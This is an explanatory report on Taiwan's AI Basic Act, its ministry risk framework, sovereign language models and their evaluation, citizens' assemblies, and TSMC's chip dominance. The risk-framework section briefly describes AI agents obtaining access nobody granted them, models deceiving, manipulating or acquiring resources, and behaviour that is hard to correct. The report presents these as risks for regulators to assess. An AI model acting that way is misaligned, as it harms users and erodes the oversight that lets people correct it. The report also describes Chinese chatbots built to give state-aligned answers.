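# Taiwan's AI Basic Act, chip dominance and cross-strait AI security

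## Taiwan's AI Basic Act: where it came from and how it works

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy that the People's Republic of China claims, though Beijing has never ruled it. Few states recognise Taiwan, and it has no seat at the United Nations. Hou Yi-hsiu, a deputy digital minister, blames a misreading of the 1971 General Assembly resolution that gave China's seat to Beijing, according to 蕃新聞's *數發部侯宜秀次長於聯大周邊會議專題演講 籲理念相近夥伴共塑「AI 向善」未來* (2026). Taiwan's government has also had no delegation at most international AI summits. It works instead through APEC, an Asia-Pacific economic forum that admits Taiwan, and through bilateral ties with partners such as the United States, the European Union and Singapore.

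The premier leads Taiwan's cabinet, the Executive Yuan. President Lai Ching-te's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) controls the cabinet, but two opposition parties, the Kuomintang (KMT) and the Taiwan People's Party (TPP), together outvote the DPP in parliament, the Legislative Yuan. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which promotes research, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA), founded in 2022, share responsibility for AI policy.

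AI policy in Taiwan began as industrial policy. The country's best-known company, TSMC, is a foundry, a manufacturer of chips that other companies design. Governments have tried to extend that strength from hardware into software and services, first with the AI Taiwan Action Plan of 2018 and then with Action Plan 2.0, which covers 2023 to 2026. Lai's programme aims to make Taiwan an "AI Island". Its core, the Ten New AI Infrastructure Projects, will cost more than NT$130 billion over four years, according to 蕃新聞's *資訊月暨教育科技展開幕 卓榮泰：投入117億推AI人才方舟* (2026).

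### From the first bill to promulgation

In May 2019 the KMT legislator Jason Hsu and 20 colleagues introduced the first AI bill, and the TPP followed with its own in September 2022. *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護*, by the copyright scholar Chang Chung-hsin (章, 2026), traces the law's history from these bills. The cabinet was slower to act, which *The Enactment of Taiwan AI Basic Act* (Yu, Hsieh and Liu, 2026) attributes partly to a deliberate decision to wait and see how other countries legislated.

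The NSTC published a draft on 15 July 2024 and took comments until mid-September. In February 2025 the cabinet gave the bill to MODA, reasoning that the bill involved national security and high-risk uses of AI, and that MODA was already responsible for risk management and data governance. The cabinet approved its own version on 28 August 2025. According to K&L Gates' *New Development* (2025), the bill required MODA to coordinate the other ministries and write regulations restricting harmful applications. But the bill did not name a "competent authority", the agency responsible for a statute, because Taiwan's basic acts by convention do not have one.

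Legislators had meanwhile produced as many as 14 versions of their own, according to Chuang and Kuo's *Taiwan's AI Basic Act passed, but poses further questions about AI regulations*. The opposition majority used these to change the cabinet's text in three places. It made the NSTC the competent authority, over DPP objections described in Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025). It created a national AI committee under the premier, although the cabinet had argued that existing coordination between ministries would be enough. It also added a rule from KMT legislators' bills that favours new technology where regulations conflict.

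One opposition proposal, from the KMT's Wan Mei-ling, did not favour developers. It would have made the protection of intellectual property one of the law's guiding principles, but the final text omits that principle. The Legislative Yuan passed the act on 23 December 2025, and it took effect on 14 January 2026, the day the president promulgated it.

### What the articles do

A basic act sets out the state's policy for a whole field and instructs ministries to carry it out. Other statutes then create the duties that inspectors and courts enforce. Chang (章) therefore classes the AI Basic Act as soft law, like the approaches of Britain, Japan and Singapore, and contrasts it with the European Union and South Korea, which legislated penalties. The statute, 總統府's *人工智慧基本法* (2026), has 20 articles and contains no fines or offences. The law firm Lee and Li notes in Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence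 2026* (2026) that it also places no obligations on private companies.

Article 3 defines AI as a system capable of operating autonomously. It takes in data or senses its surroundings and, through machine learning and algorithms, produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that affect a physical or virtual environment. Article 4 lists seven principles for the government's promotion of AI. Development should be sustainable and serve people's welfare, and humans must be able to oversee the systems. Personal data should be protected and collected only as needed, and systems should be secured against attack. AI output should carry suitable disclosures or labels so that people can judge its risks. Bias against particular groups should be avoided as far as possible, and those responsible should answer for the results.

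Article 5 requires the government to prevent AI applications from harming people's lives, bodies, freedom or property, or damaging social order, national security or the environment. It must also prevent them from breaking existing law through bias, discrimination, false advertising, misinformation or fabrication. If a ministry consults MODA and finds that a product is a high-risk application, the product must carry a clear notice or warning. MODA and other agencies must also supply or recommend testing tools, and the AI Evaluation Center is responsible for part of this work.

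Article 6 sets up the premier's committee, which brings together scholars, civil groups, industry, ministers and the heads of local governments. It must meet at least once a year and adopt national AI development guidelines, and the NSTC does its staff work. At the first meeting, on 23 June 2026, Premier Cho Jung-tai chose education, health care, finance and justice as the demonstration fields for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that reflects Taiwan's data and democratic values (中央社, *卓榮泰定調主權AI 應用涵蓋教育醫療金融司法*, 2026). Two KMT mayors on the committee, Chiang Wan-an of Taipei and Lu Shiow-yen of Taichung, did not attend (陳, *卓榮泰主持國家AI戰略委員會首次會議 成員蔣萬安、盧秀燕都缺席*, 2026).

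Article 11, the most disputed provision, instructs the government to provide "fair use", support and subsidies for AI development. If the relevant regulations conflict with others, officials should give priority to new technologies and services, as long as the result is consistent with the seven principles. Fair use is the lawful use of a copyrighted work without the owner's permission, and Chang (章) objects that no ministry can provide it. Parliament creates such exceptions by statute, and courts apply them to particular cases. He also doubts that Article 11 can override copyright law, since Taiwan's general rule is that a specific statute prevails over a general one.

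Chang's test case is the National Central Library, which by law holds every master's and doctoral thesis. He thinks the library could not invoke Article 11 to train a language model on the thesis of a student who had refused publication, because that would conflict with the principles in Article 4. However, the wording leaves room to argue that it could.

The Act works mainly through Article 16. MODA must produce a risk classification framework in line with international standards. Each ministry must then write risk-based rules for its own field where needed and help its industries draw up codes of conduct. Ministries must restrict or ban uses that cause the harms in Article 5, but only under powers that other laws give them.

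For high-risk applications, Article 17 requires the government to define who is liable and under what conditions, and to set up remedies, compensation or insurance. Research is exempt until someone tests the system in a real environment or uses the results in a product or service. The exemption covers a laboratory training a diagnostic model, for example, but not a hospital testing it on patients.

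Article 18 gives the government two years, until January 2028, to revise conflicting laws and fill gaps. Article 19 requires government agencies to assess the risks of their own AI use and adopt internal rules. In May 2026 Cho told agencies to finish those assessments by July and set up internal controls within a year, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to establish national AI strategy committee* (2026).

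### How ministries classify risk

On 7 July 2026, MODA issued the framework that Article 16 calls for (數位發展部, *人工智慧風險分類框架*, 2026). It binds only government agencies. It will affect developers and companies that use AI through the rules that ministries later base on it, as Tseng explains in *Taiwan's AI Risk Classification Framework*.

The procedure has four steps. A ministry first lists how its industries use AI or expect to use it, noting the technology and the people affected. For each use, it then marks which of 20 listed risk types apply. Next, it judges whether each marked risk could cause serious harm. Finally, it checks how far existing law and administrative measures cover the risk and decides what to add.

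| Class | Risk types |
|---|---|
| A. Flaws in the technical design of the system | Security holes and attacks; lack of transparency; behaviour that departs from human intent and social values; dangerous capabilities; privacy violations; infringement of intellectual property; unfair bias; false or misleading output |
| B. Problems in operation and human use after deployment | Over-reliance and unsafe use; loss of human autonomy; illegal content; fraud and abuse of deepfakes; use in cyberattacks; agents acting beyond their authority |
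| C. Effects on society and the environment | Unbalanced competition between companies and states; concentration of power and benefits; inequality and worse jobs; damage to the value of human creative work; environmental harm; cognitive warfare and threats to information sovereignty |

Several of these come from research on AI safety rather than from consumer protection. The entry on behaviour that departs from human intent covers systems whose developers specified their goals badly and whose conduct is then hard to correct. Dangerous capabilities include deceiving and manipulating people, acquiring resources and developing new abilities, whether a developer built them in or the system picked them up. Agents are programs that plan and carry out long tasks with outside tools. The entry on them covers agents that slowly drift from their original instructions or obtain access nobody granted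 them, and groups of agents that trigger one another faster than people can intervene.

An application is high-risk if it could seriously harm national security, basic rights, life, property, social order or the environment, even if no harm has occurred yet. Ministries must make that judgement as if no safeguards existed. A medical device can therefore be high-risk even if regulators already inspect it, because ministries consider inspections only in the fourth step. If officials cannot tell whether an application is high-risk, they must monitor it and assess it again in the next inventory.

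The responses range from industry codes, training and advice for small firms to disclosure duties, approval before launch, outside audits and, at the strictest, prohibition. A ministry may ban a use only if it would cause a harm listed in Article 5 and current technology cannot control the risk. It must also weigh what society loses by not adopting AI, including missed opportunities and weaker public services. This requirement is meant to keep regulation proportionate, but it also gives a reluctant ministry a justification for doing little. Military systems fall under defence law, not this framework.

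### A worked case: the deepfake investment advertisement

Suppose a video on a social network shows a famous businessman recommending a share-trading group. A fraudster used AI to fake his face and voice, bought the advertising space and will disappear with the viewers' deposits.

For the inventory, a ministry would describe the technology (generated video and a cloned voice) and the parties (the maker of the generation tool, the advertiser, the platform, the businessman and the investors). On the list of risks, it would mark fraud and abuse of deepfakes, false or misleading output, and illegal content, an entry that mentions false advertising. The third step is easy here because the framework's table of examples lists deepfakes that cheat people out of large sums under harm to property. The application is therefore high-risk, whatever the fraud laws already provide.

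Those laws come in only at the fourth step, and there are several. The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act of 2024, which followed a citizens' assembly on online scams, requires large online advertising platforms to verify who places and pays for an advertisement, display that information, disclose AI-generated images of people and take down fraudulent advertisements. 數位發展部's *永續發展目標自願檢視報告* (2025) lists the act and these real-name checks among the ministry's main tools against fraud. The Criminal Code adds a heavier penalty for fraud that uses fabricated images or sound of another person.

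Related provisions cover deepfakes in other settings. Making or spreading fake sexual images of a real person has been a separate crime since 2023. Under the election laws, a candidate imitated in a deepfake can ask the police to examine the recording, and platforms must then act on a removal request within two days.

A ministry would probably rate this coverage as "partial", the framework's term for measures that reduce a danger without removing it. It could then propose further measures, such as labelling content when it is generated or monitoring new scams more closely. Because the application is high-risk, the ministry would also have to require warnings and settle who compensates victims. Fraudsters won't attach warnings to their own content, so in practice the added duties can only apply to the platform and the company behind the generation tool.

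Ministries may well start with deepfakes. When parliament passed the act, it also demanded assessments of AI's impact on children, human rights and gender, and experts put deepfakes among the top three risks in each area, as 中央社's *AI應用兒少、人權與性別影響評估 專家示警深偽風險高* (2026) reported.

### What ministries have issued, and whether it is enough

Some sector guidance is older than the act. In guidelines issued in August 2023, the cabinet told officials to keep confidential material out of generative AI tools and to check the tools' output themselves. The Financial Supervisory Commission, which regulates banks, insurers and securities firms, published administrative guidance in June 2024 on how financial institutions should deploy and oversee AI. The commission encourages industry associations to copy the main points into their own codes, and advises firms without such a code to follow the guidance directly.

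Two more regulators have issued guidelines since January 2026. In June iThome's *指引*, a news index, listed the health ministry's on generative AI in medicine and the National Communications Commission's on AI in news. Under the commission's guidelines, broadcasters should label AI content throughout, have a person check it and keep records. Both documents came out before MODA finished its framework, so neither regulator can have followed the final four-step procedure. MODA drafted guidelines in March on labelling generated content, and the education ministry was planning guidelines for schools.

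The labour ministry's guidelines will appear next. In October 2026 Hou announced that they would come out that month and set out principles, without penalties, for recruitment, appraisal, monitoring and dismissal (林, 2026, *侯宜秀預告職場AI指引，招募、監控與資遣列入規畫*). On 2 December the ministry told parliament that they would instead come out on 15 December, and the labour minister said that the text would fit within the risk framework (蕃新聞, 2026, *薪資揭露修法草案年底前公布 勞動部AI指引12月中出爐*).

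Critics say the act postpones every hard duty, and on the record so far they are right. The act leaves liability for high-risk AI, compensation and binding sector rules to later decisions. In September 2026 the NSTC's deputy head, Su Chen-kang, was still describing risk management and data governance as a two-year job, according to 謝 (2026) in *AI「降速」聲浪！政院：AI發展與應用仍是全球重要趨勢*. Ministries have published only guidance since the act took effect.

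Defenders of leaving AI rules to each sector's regulator say a single rulebook would date quickly and fit no sector well. Yu and colleagues argue that risk depends on where people use a model, so a system that is harmless when it summarises office memos is dangerous when it decides which patient a hospital treats first. A health regulator understands patient triage better than a general AI authority would. The deepfake example partly supports them, since the binding duties on advertising platforms came from a fraud statute that parliament passed more than a year before the AI Basic Act. Similarly, employers already may not discriminate by sex, age or disability, whether a manager or a program reads the applications. But a job applicant who suspects a screening program of discrimination needs to know how it scored her, and guidelines without penalties cannot compel an employer to tell her.

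The second complaint concerns the division of work between the NSTC and MODA. Chuang and Kuo reported doubts at the time of passage about which of the two should manage the detailed rules, and about whether the premier's committee would duplicate existing coordination. In its *AI Risk Taxonomy and Assessment Framework*, MODA answers that the ministry in charge of each sector has final responsibility. But that ministry must still consult MODA under Article 5 if it wants to call a product high-risk. If it then finds that no existing law covers the product, it must consult the NSTC under Article 18 about how to apply the act in the meantime. A ministry may therefore have to consult both agencies about the same product, and the act has no provision for disagreement between them.

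Sector regulation works less well for general-purpose models. The procedure starts with how AI is used in an industry that a ministry supervises, but a model can have the capacity to deceive or acquire resources before any industry adopts it. Although every ministry's checklist includes dangerous capabilities, the framework makes no ministry responsible for examining the model itself.

Chang (章) considers the act's main defect to be its failure to define any rights for people affected by AI, which troubles him more than the missing penalties. The act's duties fall on the government, and if a ministry has written no rules by January 2028, an injured person has nothing specific to claim under the act.

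## Whose values AI models should follow: Taiwan's models, tests and citizens' assemblies

The risk framework makes no ministry responsible for examining general-purpose models, but the government does test how well they reflect Taiwan. According to 吳 (2026), in *數發部台灣主權AI評測出爐 本土模型「雅婷智慧」奪第4*, digital minister Lin Yi-jing wants sovereign AI because a model usually carries the views and ideology of the country that trained it, and because the servers that run it must obey the law of the country where they are located.

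A model can be under Taiwan's control without reflecting Taiwanese values, and vice versa. If a Taiwanese hospital downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own machines, patient data stay under Taiwanese law, but the answers still reflect Chinese training. An American model that a user in Taipei pays for may give answers that suit Taiwan well enough, but the US government can cut off the service.

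On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to withhold its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models from all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, according to *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality on the spot, so it disabled both models worldwide, according to a Taiwanese commentary, *當 Fable 一夜被關掉* (iamhlb, 2026). *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that access began to return on 1 July. A server in Taipei would not have helped, because the order applied to the user's nationality. Lin's second condition should therefore also require that someone in Taiwan hold the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

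### Chinese answers to Taiwanese questions

In October 2023 Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, took a trial language model, CKIP-Llama-2-7b, off its website. When users asked for the date of National Day, the model gave China's, 1 October, instead of Taiwan's, 10 October. Users reported that it also gave China's anthem and drew on China's constitution, according to *Local AI taken offline after China mix-up* (Ting and Chung, 2023). *China data slowing Taiwan’s AI efforts* (Ou and Chin, 2023) reported that the model named Xi Jinping as Taiwan's leader.

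Researchers had adapted the model from Llama 2, which Meta lets others download and modify, to better handle the Traditional characters used in Taiwan. Much of what they added was suitable, such as Wikipedia text in Traditional Chinese and abstracts of Taiwanese theses. They also used a public collection of sample instructions, the Chinese Open Instruction Generalist. Some users suspected a China-centred dataset, while Lee Yuh-jye, an Academia Sinica researcher, blamed mainland web content that had reached the model through Llama 2, and both explanations could be true. Academia Sinica replied that individual researchers had made the model, and the researcher in charge added that nobody had designed it for questions about national symbols.

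Traditional Chinese training data is very scarce. Taiwan's science council estimated in 2024 that Simplified Chinese, the mainland's script, made up at most 2% of the data in OpenAI's models, and Traditional Chinese less than 0.1%. The Control Yuan, the state body that investigates government failings, cited these figures in its 2025 inquiry into the CKIP affair. Developers can convert Simplified text into Traditional characters, but the text keeps its mainland viewpoint. They can also discard mainland material, but then they risk having too little text left and a model that invents more of its answers.

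The bias in models made in China is deliberate. In November 2025 the National Security Bureau, Taiwan's main intelligence agency, published tests of five Chinese chatbots against 15 security indicators for mobile apps. Chen reports in *Taiwan labels DeepSeek, four Chinese AI models security threats* that Tongyi Qianwen violated 11, Doubao and Tencent Yuanbao 10 each, Wenxin Yiyan nine and DeepSeek eight. The apps demanded users' locations, tried to capture screenshots and collected device details. In a separate review of content, the bureau found answers that placed Taiwan under Beijing's government and avoided words such as "democracy" and "Tiananmen Square".

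The security findings concern the apps. A company that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own computers avoids the data collection, but the model keeps its political training. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, tried to remove that training from a DeepSeek model running offline on a laptop. Tang altered the model's internal processing and got it to treat Taiwan's status as disputed, like that of Crimea or Kashmir. iamhlb reports that pushing the model straight to the opposite position failed and that the memorised material stayed in the weights.

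Chinese influence operations also use AI to make propaganda. On the day of Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024, a network that Microsoft's analysts link to China posted audio, probably AI-generated, in which Foxconn founder Terry Gou appeared to endorse another candidate. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 2.16 million items of false or disputed information in 2024, up from 1.33 million in 2023. That total covers every technique, not only AI, and does not measure how many people believed the items.

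Much of Taiwan's response comes from volunteers. Cofacts, a project of the civic programmers' community g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), lets people forward suspicious messages to a bot that replies with fact-checks. Tang, who was then the minister in charge and so not a neutral judge, told technology companies in April 2024 that the country had countered the election attacks "pretty well" and that polarisation afterwards was low.

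### TAIDE and the training corpus

The government's own model is TAIDE, the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine, which the science council began in 2023. Its engineers took Meta's Llama 2, trained it further on Traditional Chinese text and tuned it for five office tasks, which were writing articles, letters and summaries, and translating between Chinese and English in both directions. More than 6,000 people downloaded the public version in under two weeks, according to the national supercomputing centre's *TAIDE has achieved success in one year* (NCHC, 2024). When Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, the team needed only four days to train and test a new version on its existing data, according to Yang's *NSTC releases new AI language model*.

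Those data had been hard to get. The Control Yuan found that TAIDE's team had to negotiate with agencies one by one and obtained 58 public-sector datasets, only two of which were complete on the government's open-data site. The state-funded Central News Agency charged for its articles, while a private news site offered its own for free. Meanwhile, the number of full-time engineers on the project fell from six to two. By May 2025, people in the industry were describing TAIDE as stalled or suspended, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Driving AI Sovereignty in the Face of DeepSeek Rivalry*.

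It has since resumed. iamhlb reports that a newer TAIDE has 12 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a model), builds on Google's Gemma 3 and used 22 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of Traditional Chinese.

To spare later teams the same negotiations, MODA opened a public training corpus in December 2025 with 600 million tokens and standard licensing terms (Ministry of Digital Affairs, *Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus Goes Online!*). Applicants to use it include TAIDE and Google. A year later, the corpus held 6.5 billion tokens, according to 報新聞's *台灣主權AI語料庫近一年成長逾10倍 規模達65億Tokens* (2026).

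About 3.5 billion of those came from environment ministry research on subjects such as water quality and climate. A model can learn little from such reports about how people in Taiwan talk about history or politics. Transcripts from a Taiwanese-language television channel would help more. The corpus is also small. AI Singapore, a state programme, used about 100 billion tokens to adapt one version of its regional model SEA-LION and about 500 billion for another.

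### What the AI Evaluation Center measures

The AIEC has published monthly rankings of language models since October 2025. In 2024, Tang gave the technology companies an example of the detail the centre would look for. A model translating "potato" for Taiwanese readers should write 馬鈴薯 and not 土豆, which means potato in China but usually peanut in Taiwan. Tang also said the centre would share a sample of its test questions and keep the rest private (Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*).

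The current ranking covers language, knowledge of society and "Taiwan values". *讓你的AI懂臺灣！數位發展部公布臺灣主權AI評測結果，攜手產官打造可信任AI生態系* (邱, 2026) reports that the centre tests the first two with the Chinese and social-studies papers from the last five years' university entrance exams. For "Taiwan values", it asks questions on which Taiwan's parties agree with one another but not with Beijing. One question is about the media's relationship to the government, where the Taiwanese answer is that the press watches over those in power and the Chinese answer is that it speaks for them.

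On 2 September 2026 MODA released results for 188 models from Taiwan, China, the United States and Europe. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol came first, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 second and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro third. A model with 30 billion parameters from the Taiwanese company Yating came fourth. Lin said the top three each had more than a trillion parameters. Models from Foxconn's research institute and from APMIC, another Taiwanese company, made the top 20. Wang reported in *APMIC's Traditional Chinese model ACE-1 ranks in global top 5* that APMIC's model had come first on the values questions in the May round.

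These scores are weak evidence even about values. Exam papers are public, so the questions may have been in a model's training data. A model that gives the Taiwanese answer once may not give it again when someone rephrases the question, switches language or argues back. iamhlb wants the centre to test all three. The test also covers only matters on which the parties agree, so it leaves out what divides Taiwanese most, such as how close the island should be to China.

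The sovereign AI ranking shows almost nothing about safety, so a ministry can't use it to find out whether a model has dangerous capabilities. A model could rank first and still deceive its users or write scripts for fraudsters. When the centre opened, Tang described a much wider programme covering privacy, security, fairness, resilience against attacks and accountability. The centre does test products that companies submit, and had tested 90 by the end of 2025, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs.

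### Does Taiwan need a model of its own?

If American models already give the most Taiwanese answers, the cultural argument for a national model is much weaker. Local models have struggled to keep a lead. In 2024 TAME, developed at National Taiwan University, beat GPT-4o and every other competitor across 39 evaluations of local knowledge and professional exams, according to AmCham Taiwan. Two years later, three American models led on a different test, from the AIEC. Regional training raised the score of the base model for Singapore's SEA-LION from 67.25 to 72.69 on a Southeast Asian test, but Google's Gemma 4 scored 75.16 without that training.

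The legal argument still holds, because Washington had cut off the model that came second in September just three months earlier, in June. No foreign government can do that to a 30-billion-parameter model that a bank runs in its own building. American models may not succeed on values either. iamhlb cites AIEC tests in which some American models, trained on large amounts of Simplified Chinese text, gave the Chinese answer.

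These facts make a stronger case for keeping a dependable fallback than for trying to match the American companies. iamhlb proposes an open competition in which several teams would adapt downloadable foreign models with the same Taiwanese data. The state would keep the weights, training methods and tests so that it could change the underlying model later. Tai Hao-chun, a scholar at Shih Hsin University, likewise argued in an interview with Newtalk that sovereign AI does not require a country to build every layer itself, from chips to models.

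A fallback is useful only if people use it. The Control Yuan warned that companies and hospitals were adopting ready-made commercial services, which are expensive to leave once staff depend on them. In 2024, 22 of 60 firms that used MODA's shared computing chose to adapt TAIDE.

### Letting citizens decide: Polis and Uber

Officials and engineers judge what counts as Taiwanese in both the corpus and the tests. g0v developed another approach after the Sunflower Movement of 2014, when students occupied parliament over a trade agreement with China. Its volunteers worked with the government to create vTaiwan, a process for discussing new laws online and then in person. It relied on Polis, an open-source opinion tool from the United States.

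Organisers start a Polis discussion with a topic and a few short statements. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each and can add their own statements, but they cannot reply to one another, which limits quarrels. The software stores the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map, on which people who vote alike are close together, and divides the participants into groups. Finally, it identifies statements that have support in every group.

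This can give a different result from a majority vote. Suppose 800 people form one group and 200 another. If 90% of the large group and 20% of the small one back a statement, it has 76% support overall. A second statement, backed by 70% of each group, has 70% support overall. Polis scores consensus by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement (with a small correction for low numbers of votes), so the first statement gets 0.18 and the second 0.49. To score well, people who write statements have to persuade those outside their own group.

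In 2015 vTaiwan used Polis for a dispute over Uber, whose drivers were carrying passengers without taxi licences. Participants split into supporters and opponents of the company, but both groups wanted passengers to have insurance and drivers to meet proper standards. Officials then questioned Uber and taxi representatives in a broadcast meeting. In 2016 the government created a category of app-booked taxis with licensed drivers. The conflict continued, and Uber suspended its service in February 2017 after heavy fines. It returned two months later, working with licensed car-rental firms.

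Tang, who took part in vTaiwan before joining the government, and the American economist Glen Weyl built a political theory on such experiences in their book *Plurality* (2024). They argue that people disagree about many things at once, so opponents on one question are often allies on another. Social media hide this because their owners profit from attention, and anger attracts it. Tools such as Polis can reveal the hidden agreement, and decisions based on it are more legitimate and last longer than those a bare majority imposes. In their view, since AI affects everyone, the public should steer it this way rather than leave it to companies or officials.

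It is doubtful that agreement establishes legitimacy. People may agree on a statement because it is vague, or because the burden will fall on someone else. The calculation also gives no extra weight to a minority too small to form its own group on the map, such as speakers of one Indigenous language.

### The Alignment Assemblies

MODA applied these methods to AI in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an international non-profit. Their Alignment Assemblies combined an online Polis discussion with workshops in Taipei and Tainan. According to Tang, participants helped write "constitutional documents" for training TAIDE, which set out principles for how the model should behave.

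The 2024 assembly was larger and more formal. The ministry texted 200,000 people and chose, from those willing to take part, a sample that resembled the population. On 23 March more than 450 people, 120 of them practitioners in the field, met online in random groups of about ten, with an automated moderator from Stanford University. They discussed whether companies should regulate themselves or the state should step in, and then how platforms could help users and media workers judge information.

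Three proposals had overwhelming support after the discussion. AI services should identify themselves as AI and cite their sources. Platforms should temporarily suspend accounts that persistently post deceptive content. Companies whose tools generate images or video should mark the output. On 17 April Tang presented these proposals to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their representatives mostly described work already under way. YouTube, for instance, had begun in March to require labels on realistic AI videos. The Ministry of Digital Affairs said Meta and OpenAI had preliminarily agreed to submit models to the AIEC.

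Tang has since credited this assembly with leading to the fraud law that parliament passed in July 2024, a connection that is plausible but looser than Tang suggests. In its release on the event, the ministry gave the subject as information integrity and did not mention fraud. The law's duty to disclose AI-generated images of people resembles what participants asked for, but its checks on who pays for an advertisement were not among the three proposals.

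The fraud law has had visible effects. MODA fined Meta four times in 2025, for a total of NT$18.5 million. MODA's scans found 77,484 high-risk investment advertisements in the worst week, but an average of 237 a week by February 2026. The fall is large, although comparing a peak with an average exaggerates it, and the scans began before the law existed.

Critics point out that the results of such exercises bind nobody. Defenders can answer that an assembly is meant to inform parliament, not replace it, and that the fraud law made one of the public's wishes a legal duty. The companies' replies in April 2024 suggest that little would have changed without a statute.

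The small number of participants is a weaker objection, because a random sample of 400 has a margin of error of about five percentage points whatever the size of the country. The bigger problem is that people who answer a text message about AI may care about it more than others do, and matching the sample by age or region does not correct for that.

The objection that officials choose the questions is harder to answer. Polis lets participants add statements, but the ministry and its partners set the assembly's subject, and Tang selected the three proposals that the companies discussed. Tang said in 2024 that the assemblies would also help define the criteria for the AIEC's tests that machines could not check alone. But when Lin explained the "Taiwan values" questions in 2026, he said the standard was agreement between political parties.

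## Whether chip dominance protects Taiwan

Taiwan's language models, and the American models that outscore them, run largely on chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Many people in Taiwan hope this reliance makes the island too valuable for China to attack or for the United States to abandon.

### What Taiwan supplies to AI

A node is a generation of chip-making technology. TSMC calls its 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre nodes N3 and N2, and the next ones A16 and A14, for 1.6 and 1.4 nanometres. The numbers are labels, and GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) notes that not every feature on an A14 chip measures 1.4 nanometres. Customers buy newer nodes for higher speed or lower power use. A14 should run 10 to 15% faster than N2 on the same power, or use 25 to 30% less power at the same speed, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings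 Call* (2026).

TSMC earned about 70% of the world's foundry revenue in late 2025, and most estimates of its share of the most advanced chips are near 90%. Samsung and Intel are its only rivals at the 2-nanometre level. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC took in $40.2 billion, two-thirds of it from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips and server processors. Its 3-nanometre (N3) and 2-nanometre (N2) processes, which it so far runs only in Taiwan, accounted for a third of its revenue from silicon wafers.

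An AI processor also needs packaging, the step that joins separate pieces of silicon into one working part. TSMC's method for AI chips, CoWoS, places the processor next to stacks of fast memory, which come mostly from South Korea. The processor and memory sit on an interposer, which *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026) describes as a chip-sized network that lets the pieces exchange data. TSMC packages most of the world's AI accelerators, and for much of the AI boom its packaging lines limited supply more than its wafer lines did.

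Taiwanese companies, including Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, also build roughly 90% of AI servers. Foxconn alone claims about 40% of the market. But they already do much of that assembly in Mexico and the United States, and a server plant is far easier to move than a chip plant (a "fab"), so the case for a shield depends on the chips.

### The silicon shield argument

The journalist Craig Addison introduced the term "silicon shield" in a 2000 newspaper article and a 2001 book. At the time, Taiwan's strength was in computer parts generally, and Addison compared their importance to that of Gulf oil, for which the United States had gone to war in 1991. By the time President Tsai Ing-wen used the phrase in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021, it referred mainly to TSMC.

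The term covers two claims. One is that China will hold back because it needs the chips itself. The other is that the United States will fight to keep them. The two can come apart, since a China that no longer bought anything from TSMC might still fear an American intervention. Both need the same four premises:

1. Nobody could replace the chips for years.
2. A war or blockade would stop their production.
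3. The loss would hurt Beijing, or alarm Washington, enough to matter.
4. Leaders would let that loss decide whether they fight.

### Can anyone replace the chips?

Replacement is slow even for TSMC. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, told investors in July 2026 that developing a node such as A14, building the capacity and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. Part of that time comes after construction. Builders finished the structure of the second fab in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2025, but GeekRadar puts volume production in the second half of 2027, because engineers must install the equipment and get the line to produce usable chips consistently. Focus Taiwan (2026) reported that TSMC had planned to start in 2028 but brought the date forward at the urging of American customers.

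The American programme has nevertheless grown large. TSMC had committed $65 billion to Arizona by 2024, then added $100 billion in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026. The money is to pay for 12 chip and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026).

On 4 December 2026, at the ground-breaking for the fifth fab, Wei again announced a $100 billion investment, and President Trump put the total at $365 billion. TSMC then said that this was the same $100 billion it had announced in July and that the total was still $265 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). A White House official stood by the higher figure. TSMC's figure is more reliable because it is the company's own budget, but it doesn't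 measure output. When an analyst asked for a schedule in July, Wei said it would depend on the market.

The Arizona site's current capabilities are modest. Only the first fab is producing chips, and it uses N4, an improved version of the older 5-nanometre technology. N4 is enough for Nvidia's Blackwell processors but not for their successor, Rubin, which needs N3. According to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026), the second fab was due to receive its equipment in the last quarter of 2026 and the third in September 2027. TSMC began early work on its first American packaging plant only this year. Until that plant or a partner's is ready, Blackwell wafers from Phoenix must be sent to Taiwan for packaging before they can be used in servers.

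According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*, Wei said about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and beyond will be in Arizona once the site is complete. He gave that figure before the July expansion, so the share may be higher. But TSMC is building 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan, and losing the island would still remove most of the world's most advanced chips well into the 2030s. The first premise therefore holds for now, but it will weaken as TSMC's Arizona capacity grows, and the United States will be able to do without Taiwan sooner than China will.

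### American pressure and the January trade deal

The US government wants more chips made in the United States. The CHIPS Act of 2022 offered subsidies, and in 2024 TSMC agreed to an award of up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans. In return, recipients accepted ten-year limits on expanding advanced production in China. The Trump administration has relied more on tariffs. In September 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed that the United States make half the chips it needs and Taiwan make the other half. Taiwan's negotiators refused to discuss the proposal.

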